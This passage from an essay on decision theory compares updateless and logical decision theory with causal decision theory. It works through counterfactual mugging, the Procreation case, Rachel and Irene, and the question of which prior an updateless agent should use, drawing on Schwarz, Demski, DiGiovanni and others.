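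One drawback of the rule is that it evaluates every strategy as if the agent were sure to follow it. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule recommends going. An actual commitment might have kept her sober there, but a hypothetical one doesn't help her avoid drinking.

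A more common complaint is that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its present credences, not its initial ones. Meacham replies that the complaint assumes its conclusion if "reasonable" means whatever the standard theories prescribe, and that if it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent following that theory is already being reasonable. He would judge the rule by whether it gives intuitively correct answers. This reply is fair, but it doesn't help much with counterfactual mugging, where people's intuitions conflict.

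### Changing the counterfactual

LDT gets rid of the causal cutoff altogether. In the version that Arbital sets out, the agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ P(Q = π ▷ o) × U(o)

where Q is the agent's decision algorithm, o is an outcome, and the triangle marks the supposition that Q's output is π. This supposition covers every place where anything runs or predicts Q, including a forecast from before the agent existed. The informational cutoff disappears for a different reason, which is that the agent doesn't condition these probabilities on what it has observed. It chooses a whole policy first and then looks up the act for its observations.

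Arbital defends the supposition by pointing out that a given algorithm has only one possible output. Any other output is as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5, although the agent can't know which outputs are impossible until it has decided. Since the agent has to imagine impossible things anyway, it may as well do so consistently. Someone who has to imagine that 91 is prime should imagine it prime everywhere. Likewise, an agent that imagines its algorithm producing a different output should imagine that output wherever the algorithm runs.

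Arbital grants that a causal theorist could claim to be imagining only a different physical movement. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine anything impossible. When they ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they suppose that its decision procedure also chose one box. If the predictor is fallible, that choice is consistent with the box being empty. Arbital's argument is stronger when the agent plays against an exact copy of itself, because two runs of one deterministic program on the same inputs can't produce different moves.

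Schwarz also doubts that anyone knows how to suppose a mathematical falsehood in the way LDT requires. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows from the false assumption, and everything follows from it. On that approach, if LDT's output had been "take both", the closed box would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars. In addition, an agent certain of basic arithmetic is certain of facts that rule out the supposed output, so its revised probabilities would violate the laws of probability. It is also unclear whether the agent should hold its outputs in other problems fixed. If it shouldn't, LDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

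Arbital replies that many discussions of CDT also take causal counterfactuals for granted. That is true, but Schwarz can point to several detailed formulations of CDT, while LDT has nothing comparable beyond simple cases.

Removing the causal cutoff can also tie an agent to people who never predicted it. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory, the version of LDT that he uses himself. He would rather live a miserable life than never have existed.

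Suppose he values the miserable life with children at 10, a childless life at 50 and never existing at 0, and that his father's choice matches the theory's recommendation with probability m. His expected value is 10 × m if the theory recommends having children and 50 × (1 − m) if it recommends against it. The first is larger when m is above 5/6, so he then has children and lives miserably, while a CDT agent in his place remains childless and happy.

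A commenter objected that the case depends on an endless line of ancestors, each making himself miserable for the same reason. Schwarz answered that he had meant the link between father and son to be imperfect, and that even then he couldn't see a meaningful statistical sense in which the LDT agents did better. Like the hitchhiker once he is in town, the son already has what the policy is supposed to secure. But unlike the driver, who looked at the hitchhiker before deciding, the father made no prediction about his son.

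### Rachel and Irene

In an example from James Joyce, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 into the account of anyone he expected to refuse an extra $1,000. Irene, a one-boxer, refuses the $1,000 and has the million. Rachel, a two-boxer, takes the $1,000 and gets nothing more. She wishes she had Irene's options but doesn't endorse Irene's choice. Rachel thinks $1,000 was the most she could get, because the psychologist already knew her type.

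Rachel could agree that she would have bound herself to refuse if given the chance on Thursday. But she denies that this gives her a reason to refuse now, when the psychologist has already made the deposit or decided against it. This is an argument for the causal cutoff, and it doesn't depend on her having seen her bank balance.

Arbital answers that Rachel's algorithm is computing her type at that moment, and that she could be the refusing type in the same sense that anyone could do something they don't actually do. It responds to the objection that her type is already in the past with Gary Drescher's observation that a person who raises a hand today controls whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to that hand going up.

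Rachel can accept Drescher's observation without accepting the conclusion. His fact about the ancient universe is partly a fact about today, so it isn't surprising that someone can control it today. Rachel's type is also partly a fact about today, but she wants the money, and whether there was $1,000,000 in an account on Friday is wholly a fact about Friday.

Arbital also argues that LDT agents do well in a wider range of fair problems, where a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent is disposed to behave, not on why. Causal theorists instead count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's physical act. Arbital admits that LDT still doesn't have the advantage in every case. Suppose someone bombed an orphanage two days ago if, and only if, the LDT algorithm was going to pick up a certain $20 bill. An LDT agent will leave the bill alone, while a CDT agent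 will take it and see nothing unfair. Schwarz concludes that there is no neutral standard of fairness by which LDT always comes out ahead.

Arbital's remaining argument is that LDT agents want to keep their decision theory, whereas CDT agents want to replace theirs. Arbital concedes that this can't be enough by itself, because an agent that always takes the alphabetically first option would also keep its theory, since "Alphabetical" comes before "Causal" and "Logical".

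### The resolution nobody made at fifteen

Wei Dai put a version of this question to DiGiovanni in an online exchange. Dai imagines someone who is unsure whether being updateless is a good idea, and who resolves that if they ever decide it is, they will become updateless relative to the beliefs they hold today. If they later decide it is, they might notice that at fifteen they would have made the same resolution about the beliefs they held then, had they heard of the idea. Dai asks why they shouldn't correct the accident of not having heard of it by acting as if they had made the resolution at fifteen.

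DiGiovanni replied that he saw no mistake to correct. A hypothetical earlier self, choosing between plans before he knew certain facts, might have seen one, but DiGiovanni no longer decides from that position. He was also unsure that Dai's original resolution would work. If its purpose is to cooperate with agents who are now in a similar position, their choices may have little connection with one's own once everyone has learned different things.

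Dai was suspicious for another reason. If agents generally make themselves updateless when they can, nearly all later agents will descend from ones that did, and it would be odd if hardly any agents used the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni answered that those agents were bound by their predecessors and he wasn't, so it was no surprise that different things were best for him. This seems right, because the number of agents bound by earlier choices isn't evidence about what an unbound agent should do.

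But Dai also pointed out that people don't run a fixed algorithm. A CDT agent becomes updateless relative to the beliefs it has when it rewrites itself, and never wonders whether it should have used older ones. A person who is open to philosophical argument can wonder about this and might be persuaded. DiGiovanni agreed about how people think, but didn't see how it counted against his view.

His view rests on the idea that an agent's earlier and later selves are separate decision-makers, which Hedden defends in *Time-Slice Rationality*. A standard objection is that someone whose earlier and later selves are inconsistent with each other can be led into a series of bets that is sure to lose money. Hedden replies that a group of people can also act in ways that predictably leave them all worse off without any of them being irrational. Assuming that one person's selves can't do the same presupposes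 that his thesis is false.

The thesis conflicts with conditionalization, the rule that an agent's present beliefs should be its old beliefs updated on what it has learned since. The informational cutoff came from that rule but doesn't depend on it. An agent looking at a coin that landed heads has excellent present evidence against tails, whatever it used to believe, so dropping the rule doesn't give tails any weight.

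Easwaran and Stern take a middle position in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. They agree that there is no general rational pressure on a person's beliefs to cohere over time, but argue that such pressure exists in particular cases. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay could accept Hedden's objection to the general requirement and argue that the hitchhiker is one of those cases.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the case for paying by saying that, in the desert, he would gladly strap on a bomb that would blow off his arm in town unless he paid. He wonders why he shouldn't then skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, shouldn't burn $5 when the frail, harmless driver demands it once you are both safely in town. The comparison is effective, but it leaves out the driver's prediction. If the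 driver had rescued you only because he foresaw that your mother would burn the money, her refusal would look less obviously sensible, though on DiGiovanni's view she would still have no reason to burn it.

He accepts that it might be worth convincing yourself in advance that being updateless is rational. But he worries that people will then apply the idea where no earlier self could have gained anything by it. For instance, nobody ever waited in a void to learn whether they would exist.

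DiGiovanni's argument supports the informational cutoff much better than the causal one. A reader of his essay asked whether a time-slice version of functional decision theory could take one box while the box is closed, but refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed the wrong way. Hedden's thesis doesn't seem to rule this out. A self that doesn't know what is in the box can treat the forecast as varying with its choice without referring to any earlier self.

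### How far back should the agent go?

If an agent acts on older beliefs, it has to decide how old they should be. Carlsmith is sympathetic to doing what one would have committed to, but finds it hard to say which earlier standpoint should count. One could go back to just before learning the relevant news, to childhood, or to being a soul waiting to be born, and it isn't clear what such a soul would know about logic.

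There may also be no suitable moment in the agent's past. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent has to remember how the predictor's offer works while forgetting a digit it may have known for years before it heard of the offer. Carlsmith points out that nobody may ever have been in that position. An agent that consulted its actual younger self would be relying on someone who had never heard of the predictor and may have had many mistaken beliefs.

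Acting on old beliefs can also lose an agent a lot of money. For example, an updateless agent keeps paying a predictor who returns every week with the same coin toss. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers whether the versions of the agent that see heads and tails could bargain, so that neither gives up everything for the other.

Suppose the agent has $500, the predictor will make five requests for $100, and the prize for each is $10,000. Call the agent's final wealth x on the losing side of the toss and y on the winning side. A bargain that maximises x × y has the agent pay twice, so x is $300 and y is $20,500. Paying a third time would make them $200 and $30,500, which has a slightly smaller product, and paying all five times would leave the losing side with nothing.

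This matches the feeling that it makes sense to pay a few times but not forever, but Demski doesn't claim to have justified it. The losing side gets nothing from this deal, so it would have no reason to agree unless it gained something elsewhere in a larger bargain.

The lizard world is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it might be either on Earth or in a world run by lizards. The lizards value ordinary updating for its own sake, and richly reward any agent whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. The agent then finds that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards. If it is updateless, it still weighs the lizards' reward when deciding whether to refuse a mugging.

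Let λ be the initial probability of the lizard world and L the reward. With a $1,000 prize, a policy of paying on Earth is worth $450 × (1 − λ), and a policy of refusing is worth λ × L. The agent therefore refuses if L is above $450 when λ is one half, or above $449,550 when λ is one in a thousand. Imaginary lizards that rewarded a different policy could lead the agent to do almost anything else.

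A real predictor offering the opposite deal would also be a good reason to refuse the mugger, but an agent that might still meet that predictor could gain by refusing, whereas the agent on Earth can't. The informational cutoff would protect the agent on Earth by removing the lizards from its calculations once it had looked around.

Demski argues that an agent needs a broad range of initial hypotheses to learn what sort of world it is in, and that this range will include some lizards. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* makes the related claim that extreme consistency can conflict with learning. The problem doesn't show up in the usual treatment of counterfactual mugging, which gives the agent only two possibilities, heads and tails, at even odds.

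One remedy is for the agent to delay updating. At time t it uses the beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. If the delay is a year, then in the weekly mugging on a single toss, with a $1,000 prize each time, the agent pays 52 times and then stops, losing at most $5,200. Before the toss, this policy was worth ½ × ($52,000 − $5,200) = $23,400. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because each result is less than a year old when the request arrives.

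One objection is that such an agent would want to rewrite itself to remove the delay, because by its early beliefs, paying forever is better than paying for a year. Demski answers that it would be right to do so only if those beliefs were good, and that an agent with a broad prior might well rewrite itself out of ignorance. The proofs Demski and colleagues later sketched don't settle this, because they use one fixed prior to evaluate every policy.

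### Whose prior is it?

Cohesive decision theory also needs a definition of "initial credences". Meacham offers three readings: the first credences the agent actually had, the credences it ought to have had with no evidence, or those of an ideal agent in its situation. The first reading makes an agent's policy depend on whatever it happened to believe at the start, which for a person would mean the opinions of an infant. The other two avoid this, but under them the agent honours a commitment that somebody else would have made.

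An agent may not know what its initial credences were. Meacham's variant for this case averages over the credences it might have had, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. Suppose an agent that has seen heads is 80% confident that it initially thought the coin was fair, and 20% confident that it initially gave heads a 95% chance. Paying has an expected value of $450 under the first set of credences and −$45 under the second. The weighted average is $351, so the agent pays.

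Demski thinks an average of this kind can be dangerous. He imagines designers who know exactly what humans value, can build an updateless AI, and need only choose its prior. The natural choice is their own, but they can't write it down. They have narrowed it to two candidates, and an AI that gave the two even odds would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. The designers would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and drop the other, which means updating on that question. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. His more recent essay *Coherent Care* still defends the appeal of updateless decision theory but doesn't present it as perfect.

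### Possibilities nobody had thought of

An early prior can also leave out possibilities the agent hadn't conceived of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that later become aware of such a possibility. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores it and keeps to its policy. An open-minded one works out what probability it should have given the possibility when it first became updateless. It then switches to the policy that would have looked best given that probability, among those consistent with what it has already done.

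The main example is a game of Chicken much like Carol and Dan's. Suppose Carol has resolved never to give way, because she assumes that every driver can predict her and will swerve. Then Dan goes straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers would go straight no matter who they faced. With the payoffs used earlier, she gives way if she thinks she should have estimated the share of such drivers at more than 2/11.

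This makes Carol exploitable. If Dan is an ordinary predictor, he can foresee that going straight will give her the idea, and he wins because it does. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that looks best by its revised prior. They prefer to accept the exploitation, because otherwise Carol would have to keep to a plan she now thinks was a mistake from the start.

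Revising a prior in this way is different from conditioning on evidence, and it doesn't undo conditioning that has already happened. An agent that becomes updateless only after seeing heads had already considered tails and ruled it out. It goes back only to the moment it became updateless, when it already knew the coin had landed heads, so it still gives tails no weight.

The rule does help an agent that became updateless before the toss but had never imagined anything like counterfactual mugging. When the predictor explains the game and asks for $100, this agent can work out that it should have given the coin even odds at the time, so it pays.
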